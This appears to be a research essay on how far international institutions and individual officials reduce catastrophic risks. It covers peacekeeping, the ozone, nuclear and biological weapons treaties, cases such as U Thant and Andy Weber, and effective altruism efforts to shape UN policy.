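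These studies still leave room for doubt, since the Council might send more troops when it expects a conflict to calm down. *The Promise of Peacekeeping* (Carnegie and Mikulaschek, 2020) addresses this problem by using the rotation of Security Council seats among African countries, which has little to do with how any particular war is going. While a country holds a seat, it gets more peacekeepers sent to the places it cares about. The study finds that these extra peacekeepers protected civilians. This method only works if a seat on the Council doesn't affect the war in some other way, for example through aid, and Gilligan and Sergenti had doubted that anyone could find a valid instrument of this sort. But it is reassuring that such different methods agree.

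Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2019) simulated what would have happened between 2001 and 2013 if the UN had spent $200 billion on peacekeeping with strong mandates. They estimated that this would have reduced major armed conflict by up to two-thirds compared with a world without peacekeepers, and prevented 150,000 battle deaths. That comes to about $1.3 million per life saved, not counting deaths from hunger and disease or the economic damage of war.

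So a UN body can change what armed groups do. But peacekeepers would be of little use against the largest dangers. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a mission, and a force of 10,000 could not stop two nuclear powers from fighting. Peacekeeping might indirectly lower the risk of a catastrophic war by calming local conflicts before great powers join them, but none of these studies measures that effect.

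### The ozone layer

There are too few cases to study catastrophic risks statistically, so the best anyone can do is examine individual agreements closely and ask what would have happened without them.

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of these treaties. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed on the protocol, which required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a near-total phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones. All UN member states have since joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

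Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) modelled a world in which nobody regulated CFCs and production grew by 3% a year. In their model, two-thirds of the world's ozone is gone by 2065, and the midday summer sun in a city such as Washington burns skin in about five minutes. Without the Montreal Protocol, governments would surely still have acted before 2065, but later and less consistently than they did, which would have averted some of this damage but not all of it.

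Some of the cuts in CFCs did not depend on a treaty. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In the late 1980s its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that further cuts would benefit Americans far more than they cost, even if other countries did nothing. Murdoch and Sandler (1997) concluded that the cuts countries made in the first years of the Montreal Protocol were much like what each would have chosen without it.

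That argument is fairly convincing for rich countries in the 1980s, but less so for China and India later. Both had large populations about to buy their first refrigerators and little reason to pay more for them, and both joined only after the 1990 meeting set up the protocol's fund for developing countries.

The protocol also deals with violations flexibly. According to Meyer, the secretariat passes reports of non-compliance to a committee, which passes them to a meeting of all the members, and that meeting can offer help or impose penalties. Members that try to comply but fall short mostly get help. When Russia missed its deadline in the 1990s, other countries helped pay to close its CFC factories, and production there ended in 2000. A more deliberate violation came to light in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Any country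 can detect this kind of violation by measuring the air, without needing permission to inspect, and scientists used measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions dropped back within a couple of years.

Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian microbiologist who headed the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) from 1975 to 1992, did more than any other official to bring the protocol about. He could not compel governments to act, but he could call meetings, choose whom to invite and propose texts. UNEP began coordinating research on ozone in 1977, when the science was still disputed. In April 1987, with the United States pressing for deep cuts and the European Community resisting, UNEP brought together scientists whose models had given conflicting forecasts. The models agreed fairly well when they used the same assumptions,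 which made it harder for governments to use the uncertainty as an excuse. Tolba then met privately with the heads of the most important delegations in small groups and worked through the numbers with them. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, gave Tolba much of the credit in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991).

Without Tolba as head of UNEP, countries would probably still have reached some agreement on CFCs, though it might have been weaker or come a few years later. The United States wanted a strong treaty, Congress was threatening trade measures, and DuPont, the largest producer, had begun to support international limits in 1986. But even a short delay would have done lasting harm, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Tolba was less successful on climate change. He wanted UNEP to lead the talks on a climate treaty, but in 1990 the General Assembly put them under its own authority,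 and the resulting 1992 treaty had no binding cuts. With the same skill, he seems to have achieved far more where the major governments were already close to agreeing.

### Nuclear weapons

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, all members except the five recognised nuclear powers give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the IAEA. In return, they get access to civil nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

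President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The gap between Kennedy's number and nine doesn't show how much the treaty achieved, because Kennedy was describing a fear and most countries that joined had no wish for a bomb. Some that did want one stopped for other reasons. The United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, both of which relied on it for protection. Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries that depend on the United States from starting weapons programs, so sanctions are mostly imposed in cases where they fail.

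Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to separate the effect of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty from the motives of the countries that joined it. They adjusted for how willing each country was to make such commitments and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. That adjustment is only as good as the estimate of each government's willingness, which nobody can observe directly. The treaty's effect is also hard to separate from that of American pressure, because the treaty gave the United States a legal standard to hold countries to and inspectors to check compliance.

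A country declares to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors count it, seal it, film it and take samples. They aim to notice in time if enough material for a bomb goes missing. For plutonium, the IAEA's threshold is 8 kilograms. Inspection is feasible because enriching uranium or extracting plutonium takes large, specialised plants.

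In the 1980s the system missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, even though inspectors regularly visited the country's declared sites and part of the programme was in other buildings at the same complex. It was discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it. Inspectors had done better in North Korea, where their samples showed in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea still got the bomb, because other states never found a way to stop it.

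The IAEA reported in detail on Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium. In June 2025 its board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. Inspectors then lost track of much of the material they had been monitoring. Governments had learned from the IAEA's reports how close Iran was to a weapon, but the agency could not control how they responded.

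Inspections help most when a country has nothing to hide and wants others to believe it. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1991, and the IAEA was able to check its account. Argentina and Brazil, rivals with secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint inspectorate in 1991, so neither had to take the other's word. Neither joined the NPT until several years later.

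The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear powers lower than it would have been, though nobody knows by how many. That reduces the chance that a nuclear weapon is used. The treaty does much less to reduce the risk of a war large enough to threaten civilisation, because it left the biggest arsenals in place. US-Russian agreements set the limits on those.

### Biological weapons

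The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Nearly every country has joined it, but it provides no inspections.

The Soviet Union was one of the three states that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soon after signing it, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) describes it as the largest in history. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on tainted meat. Western governments had suspicions but no way to test them. They learned the scale of the programme in 1989 from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik. In 1992, President Yeltsin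 admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

The Biological Weapons Convention also didn't cause the best-known case of a country giving up biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons and didn't want poorer countries to acquire a cheap substitute. The treaty may even have made the Soviet Union's illegal programme more valuable, because its rivals had disarmed. But the Soviet Union was building these weapons before 1972, and some of its scientists believed the Americans were cheating too. Without the treaty, the Soviet programme would most likely still have existed, along with an unknown number of others.

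How much the convention has achieved depends on that unknown number. No government today admits to having biological weapons or defends them in public. Members must also outlaw them at home, which gives police a basis for acting against private groups. But many governments found the weapons unreliable and might have dropped them anyway. The US government still accuses Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes, and without inspections other countries can't easily check.

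Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have tried to add verification to the treaty. Government experts reviewed 21 possible measures in 1992 and 1993, and formal negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. The draft would have required countries to declare relevant facilities and accept visits. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories.

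The American objection had some force. A few vials of a pathogen can grow into a dangerous quantity within days, so inspectors can't track pathogens by amount as they do plutonium. The same equipment makes vaccines and weapons, and staff can clean up a laboratory before inspectors arrive. But a verification system can be useful without catching every cheat. Biopreparat needed large factories and thousands of staff, and visits to those sites would have forced the Soviet government to refuse access or invent explanations. When American and British teams visited some of the sites in 1991, they left convinced that the programme was real. A small modern laboratory would be far easier to hide than those factories.

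Members put compliance and verification back on the agenda in December 2022, when they set up a working group. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. The working group is still negotiating, and had no agreed report after its August 2026 session. Delegates have made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science, but it would only help members keep up with the danger and would not provide for laboratory inspections.

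States could also use existing law to regulate companies that make DNA to order, which could unwittingly supply the parts of a dangerous virus. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the Biological Weapons Convention and a Security Council resolution already provide a legal basis for requiring these companies to screen their orders. It argues that states need only clarify this, although consensus will be difficult in the present political climate. Health agreements are also weakly monitored. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* points out that countries mostly grade their own readiness for epidemics and that external reviews are voluntary.

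### When agreements work, and what averages miss

The three treaties differ in ways that go a long way towards explaining their results.

| | Montreal Protocol | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | Low once substitutes existed | Low for most; high for states that feel threatened | Low for most |
| Can others detect cheating? | Yes, from the air | Often, but secret sites are harder | Rarely |
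| Reward for members | Trade, and money for poorer countries | Civil nuclear technology | Little |
| Response to violations | Help first, then penalties | Sanctions, if the great powers agree | A complaint to the Security Council |

Agreements have worked best where the most powerful states wanted the result, complying was cheap or someone else paid, and others could see violations. Formal penalties seem less important, and few treaties have them. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement* cites a list by Skodvin and Hovi that contains only five such treaties. Diplomats have some control over the conditions for success. For example, scientists and negotiators made CFC violations easy to detect and found the money that brought in China and India. An AI agreement would resemble the NPT if it limited large data centres, which are hard to hide,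 and the BWC if it tried to control software that anyone can copy.

Average effects are a reasonable guide to what an ordinary treaty will do, and a reason to be sceptical of anyone who proposes a new one and assumes it will work. They are a poor guide to how much good treaties do in total, because the synthesis gives no extra weight to treaties with more at stake. If nineteen treaties out of twenty achieve nothing and the twentieth saves the ozone layer, the twenty together are well worth the effort even though the typical one is useless. Someone choosing a career would then need to know whether they could recognise the twentieth in advance, and the conditions above give only rough help.

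If a catastrophe has never happened, the historical record provides little evidence of whether an institution makes it less likely, even when the institution is very effective. Suppose that the chance of a global nuclear war is 1% a year without some institution and 0.5% with it. The chance of getting through 80 years without a global nuclear war is then about 45% without the institution and 67% with it. Eighty years without such a war are only one and a half times as likely with the institution, so they are weak evidence that it works. Yet halving the risk would have about a 22% chance of preventing a global nuclear war over the next 80 years. Researchers have to rely on things they can count, such as nuclear-armed states or tonnes of CFCs, and infer the risk of catastrophe from those. The chemistry makes that inference fairly secure for CFCs, but for nuclear and biological weapons it remains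 a matter of judgement.

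## How much can one person change?

International officials such as Mostafa Tolba have no vote, and national diplomats vote as their governments instruct. Both therefore have to influence decisions indirectly, and most of the evidence on how much they can change this way comes from a few well-documented cases.

### Influence without a vote

The WHO's early work on smallpox gives examples of several methods. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) reconstructs much of that work from unpublished papers.

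Whoever writes the first draft decides much of what others will argue about. In March 1958 the Soviet government showed its supporters among WHO officials a draft resolution on eradicating smallpox. The draft asked the WHO to create a special section for smallpox control, but the version governments considered in June did not include that request. Staff can also leave things out of reports. WHO assessors found little political support for eradication in Afghanistan and doubted the commitment of local medical officers, but officials at headquarters cut these criticisms to avoid endangering future cooperation.

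Officials also gain influence by knowing things that governments don't. In 1958 several delegations wanted to know what smallpox eradication would cost. The WHO's Director-General, Marcolino Candau, sent every member a questionnaire and got 50 replies, some from countries without the disease. He admitted that the information was incomplete, but used it to propose what every national campaign should include.

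Someone who sets the agenda or chairs a meeting can stop an idea as well as help it. In 1961 Peru proposed paying for smallpox work out of the WHO's regular budget. It withdrew the proposal after the chair, W. A. Karunaratne of Ceylon, pointed out that the Assembly had just committed money to malaria for three years and that members were worried about having to pay more.

Once governments have passed a resolution, staff can cite it in arguments for years. Britain's Lister Institute, which trained people to make vaccines, was reluctant to accept a South Korean vet who ran the country's vaccine production. WHO officials found outside experts to assess the candidate and the laboratories in Seoul, and kept pressing until the institute accepted the vet. This is probably more typical of an international official's successes than the famous cases below.

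Officials can also bring together people who would not otherwise meet, as Tolba did with the ozone modellers. Mediators go further by carrying proposals between governments. A leader can sometimes accept an idea from a mediator when accepting it from the other side would look like surrender.

Staff may help design new organisations. Johnson (2016), in *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations*, found that when international officials take part in creating a new body, governments are less likely to get vetoes and other formal controls over it. Examples include the World Food Programme and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But governments have found other ways to keep control, such as giving money only for purposes they choose.

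### Do officials have power of their own?

Political scientists disagree about how much influence international officials have. *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (Barnett and Finnemore, 1999) argues that international bureaucracies have power independent of the states that created them, and that this power comes from legitimacy and from control of information and expertise. They have legitimacy because people tend to accept rules that seem rational and impersonal, and international officials present themselves as neutral servants who merely apply such rules. Expertise helps explain why the World Bank has influenced development policy far out of proportion to its share of aid money, partly because for decades it attracted so many of the recognised experts.

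Officials use this power to classify people and problems, settle what words mean, and spread ideas about how states should behave. The UN refugee agency's definition of a refugee greatly affects the people it covers or leaves out. When UN officials began to describe security as the safety of individuals as well as of states, they gave the UN more reasons to intervene inside countries. People who try to get the UN to talk about existential risk hope for a similar effect.

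Barnett and Finnemore think the same features make these organisations fail. Rules that make a bureaucracy reliable can become ends in themselves. UN officials came to treat elections as proof that a mission had succeeded, and held them in Bosnia, where the results ratified the ethnic cleansing that outsiders had intervened to prevent. Officials with general expertise can also overlook local facts. In the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the International Monetary Fund prescribed budget cuts and high interest rates, roughly as it had in Latin America, and later admitted that this had made matters worse.

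Exceptions can also become so routine that staff forget they were exceptions. Barnett and Finnemore suspect that this happened as the refugee agency became more willing to return people to countries they had fled, though they knew of no study of the process in an international organisation. Staff who share a profession and get little feedback may stop noticing evidence that they are failing. Departments can also have incompatible ideas of the mission. UN officials in Bosnia disagreed about whether to put neutrality or helping civilians first, and the UN's policies contradicted one another.

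Talented recruits face these pressures too. The organisation will train them in its routines, and someone who carries out a bad routine very well may do more harm than someone mediocre.

Realists such as Mearsheimer and Susan Strange hold the opposing view, that international staff do what states want, or at least what powerful states allow. On this view, officials mostly spread ideas that strong states already favour, so the officials' apparent power is really the power of those states. States may also be to blame for the failures. Robert Keohane observed that organisations often adopt weak policies because disagreements among governments have ruled out anything better.

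If this is right, replacing one official with another should change very little. Barnett and Finnemore reply that detailed studies of the European Union, the World Bank and UN peacekeeping all found staff pursuing their own agendas. They also cite research on human rights, weapons taboos and the environment, areas where organisations successfully promoted policies that strong states did not at first support. These studies show that the strict version of the opposing view is false, but not how often officials get their way, since scholars have good reason to write about cases where something interesting happened.

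A third approach treats states as employers who cannot watch their staff all the time. It suggests that officials have the most freedom when governments are divided, badly informed or not paying attention, and the least when a great power cares a lot about the outcome. This seems about right and fits the following cases fairly well.

### Zhdanov, Henderson and smallpox

Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, presented the 1958 resolution on eradicating smallpox. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, later nominated Zhdanov as the best person who ever lived.

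Zhdanov succeeded with a proposal that had failed when Brock Chisholm, the WHO's first Director-General, made it in 1953. The regional committees had disagreed about Chisholm's plan for a worldwide campaign, and several governments had doubted that eradication was possible.

Unlike Chisholm, Zhdanov had a great power's vaccine and votes behind him. The Soviet Union offered 25 million doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which survives in hot climates. It had eliminated smallpox at home in the 1930s, but its negotiators admitted that they could not stop infected travellers from bringing it back. That supported Zhdanov's argument, described in *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*, that even countries without smallpox would gain from eradication. The historian Nancy Stepan thinks governments also wanted to welcome the Soviet Union back to the WHO after years of absence.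 Bhattacharya and Campani give more weight to the negotiations beforehand.

Without Zhdanov, someone would probably have made the proposal again within a few years. The Americas had been running a regional campaign since 1950, and air travel was making rich countries nervous about imported cases. In the 1970s, Zhdanov also chaired the council that guided the Soviet biological weapons programme, according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history.

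The 1958 vote brought in little money. In 1963 the Assembly rejected an American proposal to give the campaign $10 million from the WHO's regular budget. But countries carried out trial campaigns, and Bhattacharya and Campani argue that this neglected early work made the later expansion possible. In 1965 President Johnson endorsed eradication. Candau then proposed a $180 million plan, which D. A. Henderson, an American epidemiologist, and Isao Arita, a Japanese colleague, had helped prepare. Britain wanted to limit spending to $1 million, but a majority voted for the expansion in 1966.

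Henderson took charge of the expanded programme that October. According to the tribute *Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, MD, MPH (1928–2016) Smallpox Eradication* (2017), 33 countries still had endemic smallpox in 1967, with 10 to 15 million cases a year. The last natural case occurred in October 1977.

People who took part disagree about how much of this was Henderson's doing. Henderson and Arita, who both ran the programme, differ on whether their boss, Candau, supported it. In *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, an interview, Henderson recalled that Candau thought eradicating a disease was impossible. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* repeats a story that Candau wanted an American director so that the Americans would get the blame when the programme failed. But Arita remembered Candau defending the goal before the WHO's board in 1966, and Bhattacharya and Campani found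 that Candau flew to Washington to secure American support. Candau may have doubted that eradication was possible and worked for it anyway.

More than 150,000 people worked on the campaign, and India's national and state governments kept firm control of operations on their territory. Arita later ran the WHO's smallpox unit, so there was at least one capable alternative to Henderson, and the campaign might well have succeeded under someone else.

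But they might have taken longer, and even a short delay would have meant many more deaths from smallpox. Suppose 10 million people caught it each year and a fifth of them died. That is 2 million deaths a year, so starting the intensified campaign one month later would have led to about 170,000 more deaths. A very good manager could plausibly have saved a month over ten years. So Henderson could have been quite replaceable and still have saved more people than almost any doctor.

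### U Thant and the Cuban missile crisis

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba and that the US Navy would stop ships carrying weapons there. U Thant, a Burmese diplomat, had been acting Secretary-General of the UN for less than a year. *Unsung Mediator* (Dorn and Pauk, 2009) argues that historians have overlooked how much Thant did to end the crisis peacefully.

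On 24 October, after almost half the UN's members had urged him to step in, Thant proposed that for two or three weeks the Soviet Union stop sending arms to Cuba and the United States suspend its blockade. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador, wanted the message delayed by a day because it did not mention the missiles already in Cuba, but Thant refused. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, called it "a very dangerous message", and the Soviet ambassador scolded Thant for not condemning the blockade. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the proposal.

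For the most important Soviet ships, the timing doesn't fit Stevenson's later claim to the Senate that Thant's intervention had made the ships turn away. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, Khrushchev ordered ships to turn around shortly after Kennedy's broadcast, which was two days before Thant wrote. The National Security Archive's *The "Eyeball to Eyeball" Myth* (2008) describes a reconstruction of ships' positions in which those carrying missiles were already heading back on 24 October.

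Thant probably made more difference to the other Soviet ships, which kept coming. Late that night Kennedy suggested that Thant might ask Khrushchev to hold them back, which would let Khrushchev stop without seeming to give in to the Americans. The State Department drafted the message, Stevenson gave it to Thant the next morning, and Thant sent it to Khrushchev almost word for word as his own proposal. Khrushchev agreed to keep his ships out of the area.

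An American official could write that message, but it worked only because Thant, a neutral party, sent it. Thant's efforts also slowed the Americans down. Kennedy told Macmillan that he didn't want to sink a ship while Thant was trying to get the Russians to stay away, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk argued for waiting on Thant's talks before extending the blockade to fuel.

Thant's contribution to the settlement is harder to judge. He suggested publicly on 24 October, and again in a telephone call to Rusk two days later, that the Soviet Union remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. That became the public half of the deal, but the historians Ernest May and Philip Zelikow think a Soviet official may have given Thant the idea. The president's brother settled the secret half, the removal of American missiles from Turkey, directly with the Soviet ambassador.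 Khrushchev's fear of an American invasion also gave him a strong reason to settle. When Thant went to Havana to arrange UN inspections, Fidel Castro refused to allow them.

The historian Martin Sherwin believed that the crisis might have ended in violence if the UN had not existed, and his book *Gambling with Armageddon* (2020) calls Thant's own role critical. But it is hard to separate Thant's contribution from that of his office. His predecessor, Dag Hammarskjöld, had mediated before, and Macmillan was sure that he would have gone to Cuba too. A more timid Secretary-General might have given in to Stevenson's request for a delay, though perhaps that would have changed nothing. If Thant lowered the chance of a nuclear war by even one percentage point, his work that week was among the most valuable any official has done.

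### Andy Weber and the uranium in Kazakhstan

Zhdanov, Henderson and Thant all held senior posts, but Andy Weber was a young diplomat at the US embassy in Kazakhstan when, according to 80,000 Hours, a car mechanic asked whether he would like to buy some uranium. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* says the offer came in 1993 from Vitaly Mette, who ran a metallurgical plant in the north-east of the country. The accounts are compatible if the mechanic was relaying Mette's offer. Mette said the plant had 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium left over from a Soviet submarine project, enough for dozens of warheads.

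Weber's superiors doubted that the uranium existed, but Weber pursued the lead for months, and it turned out to be real and poorly guarded. In November 1994 an American team flew 581 kilograms of it to Tennessee, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*. *Project Sapphire* (Kassenova, 2022) describes how the trucks carrying the uranium slid on black ice on the way to the airport at three in the morning.

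Many other people made this possible. The National Security Archive (2014) describes a joint operation with Kazakhstan's government, and Kazakh sources cited by the Nuclear Threat Initiative credit President Nazarbayev with starting it. Janet Bogue, another American diplomat in Kazakhstan, found the Kazakhs eager to cooperate. ADST's *Operation Sapphire* (2020), a collection of diplomats' recollections, presents the United States as the main obstacle. An embassy can have a lot of influence in that situation because it knows how to persuade its own government.

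Mette wanted to deal with the Americans, so he would probably have tried another American if Weber had laughed at the offer. But he might have tried another country next, or a thief might have stolen the uranium first. Weber's contribution was to take an absurd-sounding offer seriously and keep pursuing it when his superiors didn't. A bomb made from that uranium could have killed a few hundred thousand people in a large city, which is far short of a global catastrophe but still a great deal for one person to have helped prevent.

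### Famous successes and ordinary careers

All these people are well known because things turned out well. A diplomat who spends months investigating a uranium rumour that proves false doesn't appear in a careers guide, and neither does a mediator whose appeal both sides ignore.

80,000 Hours lists diplomats who plausibly had a direct positive impact. One example, Mike Pompeo's part in defusing a nuclear crisis between India and Pakistan, rests on Pompeo's own account. Another is Prudence Bushnell's failed attempt to prevent the Rwandan genocide. The list gives no examples of diplomats making things worse.

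A fair sample would include such people, and sometimes the same person would belong in both groups. Yasushi Akashi led the UN's mission in Cambodia with some success, keeping it neutral and avoiding force. The UN then sent him to Yugoslavia, where critics cited by Barnett and Finnemore say he stuck to the same principles and failed to defend the safe havens in Bosnia when force would probably have worked. Someone who knew only about Cambodia would think Akashi's career showed the value of a skilled diplomat.

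Abi Olvera and Dan Spokojny, two former American diplomats who recommended the US Foreign Service in a 2022 forum post, put the chance of a large policy impact early in a career at "maybe 1%". They say most early assignments bring little influence, but a junior officer occasionally ends up in the right place. Their example is a diplomat who handles biosecurity in China when a crisis breaks out and whose reports the president suddenly depends on to make decisions. They expect the odds to improve considerably after the first four or five years, when officers have more choice of assignment.

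The figure is a guess by two people who know the work, not based on a count of cases, but it is useful for thinking about selection effects. The Foreign Service has about 8,000 generalists. If each had a 1% chance of a large impact early on, about 80 would have a story like Weber's. Those stories could fill a book of inspiring examples even though the other 7,920 or so generalists had no such impact.

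A reader of the post doubted even the 1%. The reader suggested that senior officials take over in a crisis and sideline junior staff. Senior officials may listen to junior staff about local conditions but not about what to do. They may think junior staff don't see the wider picture or share the president's priorities, or may see them as rivals for recognition.

Weber's case suggests that this doubt is largely right about crises but too pessimistic overall. He had room to act because nobody important was interested yet. A junior diplomat's best opportunity may come before a problem becomes a crisis, when the work is to notice something and persuade others to look at it. Olvera and Spokojny also point out that many countries' embassies have fewer than ten diplomats. A junior officer there may be a quarter of the team working on policy, though the government they represent has less influence.

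### Trying to change the UN from outside

The best-documented attempt by people close to effective altruism to influence the UN began in 2020, when the UN turned 75 and its members asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for recommendations about its future. His report, *Our Common Agenda*, came out in September 2021.

Toby Ord, who contributed as an outside expert, stressed that "future generations" does not just mean young people, and that international institutions should prepare for risks much worse than Covid-19, including existential ones. Both points are in the published text. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, also had contacts in Guterres's office, and some of the discussions went back more than five years. The outsiders were also lucky that the Secretary-General was already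 interested and that the pandemic strengthened their case. They couldn't control how the UN used their vocabulary, and one passage describes large-scale disinformation as an existential risk.

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a small organisation in Geneva, hoped to use this opening. It began connecting researchers with UN officials and delegates in 2021, and a year later published an unusually candid account of its results.

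The institute's most concrete success was arranging a dinner between biosecurity researchers from Oxford and senior figures from national delegations and international organisations. The researchers were coming to Geneva for a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention. The dinner cost $6,000 to $7,000, including staff time, and a biosecurity grantmaker said they would have paid about $50,000 for it.

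That would be a return of seven or eight to one, if the grantmaker's valuation was right. But the valuation is one person's estimate of what the contacts were worth, reported by the organisation that held the dinner. Nobody has traced a change in any country's policy to the dinner. The institute describes its estimates of counterfactual impact as educated guesses at best.

The institute and CSER also held workshops for more than 30 researchers and people working in disarmament and disaster reduction. Afterwards, the UN's disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council said they wanted to understand global catastrophic risk better. That result looks better in hindsight, because the two bodies published Sundaram and Mani's review of the subject in 2025. The workshops may have contributed to this, but many other things happened in between.

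The institute asked the effective altruism movement's main grantmaking funds for about $600,000 in six applications and got $46,000. It also got money from the Swiss government and private donors. According to the institute, the funds were cautious mainly because it had little record of doing policy work without causing harm. A clumsy introduction can put officials off an idea for years, and closing an organisation is harder than ceasing to pay two people. The institute thought the risk of harm was low, partly because it left policy recommendations to subject experts.

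In a comment he called overly negative and perhaps inaccurate, the forecaster Nuño Sempere asked the institute what its invitation to help develop *Our Common Agenda* involved. He had once tried to find out how governments chose the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and how much the goals had changed American aid, but couldn't really tell. So he asked the institute, which wanted about $4 million up to 2025, to estimate how much that money would improve *Our Common Agenda* and how much other money the agenda would influence. In his own rough model, the institute influenced the agenda, the agenda influenced the next set of development goals, and the goals influenced foreign aid. He guessed that the model was wrong, but had no better one.

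Sempere did think the small grant made sense as a bet on an unlikely but large success. He later wrote that his criticisms had not exactly been wrong, but that he had held people trying to run an organisation to an "inhuman" standard and would now send such comments privately. The institute thanked him and said a detailed response was not the best use of its time. By then it had secured about two years of funding.

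That is an understandable answer from a tiny organisation, but it left open the most important question, which was Sempere's question about how words in a UN document lead to anything else. Governments gave a partial answer in September 2024, when they adopted the Pact for the Future at the Summit of the Future. Its opening paragraphs mention "rising catastrophic and existential risks", so the vocabulary was still there after three years of negotiation, but the proposals did less well.

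| Proposal in *Our Common Agenda* | What happened |
|---|---|
| A declaration on future generations | Governments adopted one alongside the Pact |
| A special envoy for future generations | Governments took note of the idea |
| A new role for the dormant Trusteeship Council as a voice for future generations | Governments did not agree to it |
| An Emergency Platform for global crises | Governments asked the Secretary-General to consider ways of improving the UN's response within existing powers |
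| A Futures Lab | The Secretary-General set one up |
| A regular report on global risks | The UN published the first in 2025 |

Guterres set up a research unit and commissioned a report, which he could do without asking governments for new powers. Governments weakened the Emergency Platform, which might have given the Secretary-General more power in a crisis. The declaration on future generations is not legally binding.

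The most substantial new bodies from the summit deal with AI. An agreement on digital technology, adopted with the Pact, led to the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue. *Our Common Agenda* had suggested regulating AI in line with "shared global values", and the researchers who talked to Guterres's office may have helped get AI onto the UN's agenda early. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by 2024 many governments wanted to discuss AI regardless of whether they had been briefed on existential risk.

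## Do these institutions lack talent?

People who recommend these careers often say that multilateral institutions are short of talent, but they can mean different things. They may mean that staff lack general ability, so reports are muddled and projects run late. They may mean that staff know too little about technical subjects such as AI, biology or how to verify a weapons ban. Or they may mean that hardly any officials, however able or expert, treat global catastrophic risk as a priority.

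An institution can have one of these shortages without the others. A secretariat full of excellent lawyers may have nobody who can tell whether a test of an AI model was any good, and an excellent virologist may spend thirty years on measles without working on engineered pandemics. So a clever generalist who joins a body that lacks biologists doesn't fix its shortage.

### Zombie organisations

The most direct statistical evidence that staff matter comes from organisations that promote trade. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) classified 70 of them year by year between 1948 and 2013 as alive, zombies or dead. An organisation was alive if it met at least once that year and its members traded with one another at least as much as predicted by the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar factors. A zombie was still active, but its members traded less than predicted.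 An organisation was dead if a standard yearbook left it out or listed it as inactive. About 52% of the sample were alive, nearly 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

These categories are crude. One meeting a year is a low bar for counting an organisation as alive, and an organisation can fail at its original job while doing well at another. The Economic Community of West African States did little to liberalise trade, but from 1990 it turned to security and built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Survival also doesn't show that an organisation is useful. *Death of international organizations* reports that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died, and that those with large and varied memberships are more likely to survive. The UN's membership is both large and varied, so it would probably survive even if it achieved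 very little.

Gray had no direct data on staff quality, so the study uses hardship pay, the extra money the US State Department gives its own employees for living in difficult cities, to compare the cities in a region that host secretariats. Gray reasons that talented people can choose where to work and will avoid a dangerous or unpleasant city. For example, two trade bodies in southern and eastern Africa recruit from largely the same countries. One has its headquarters in Gaborone, where American officials get no hardship pay. The other is in Lusaka, where the premium rose from 10% in 1997 to 20% in 2007.

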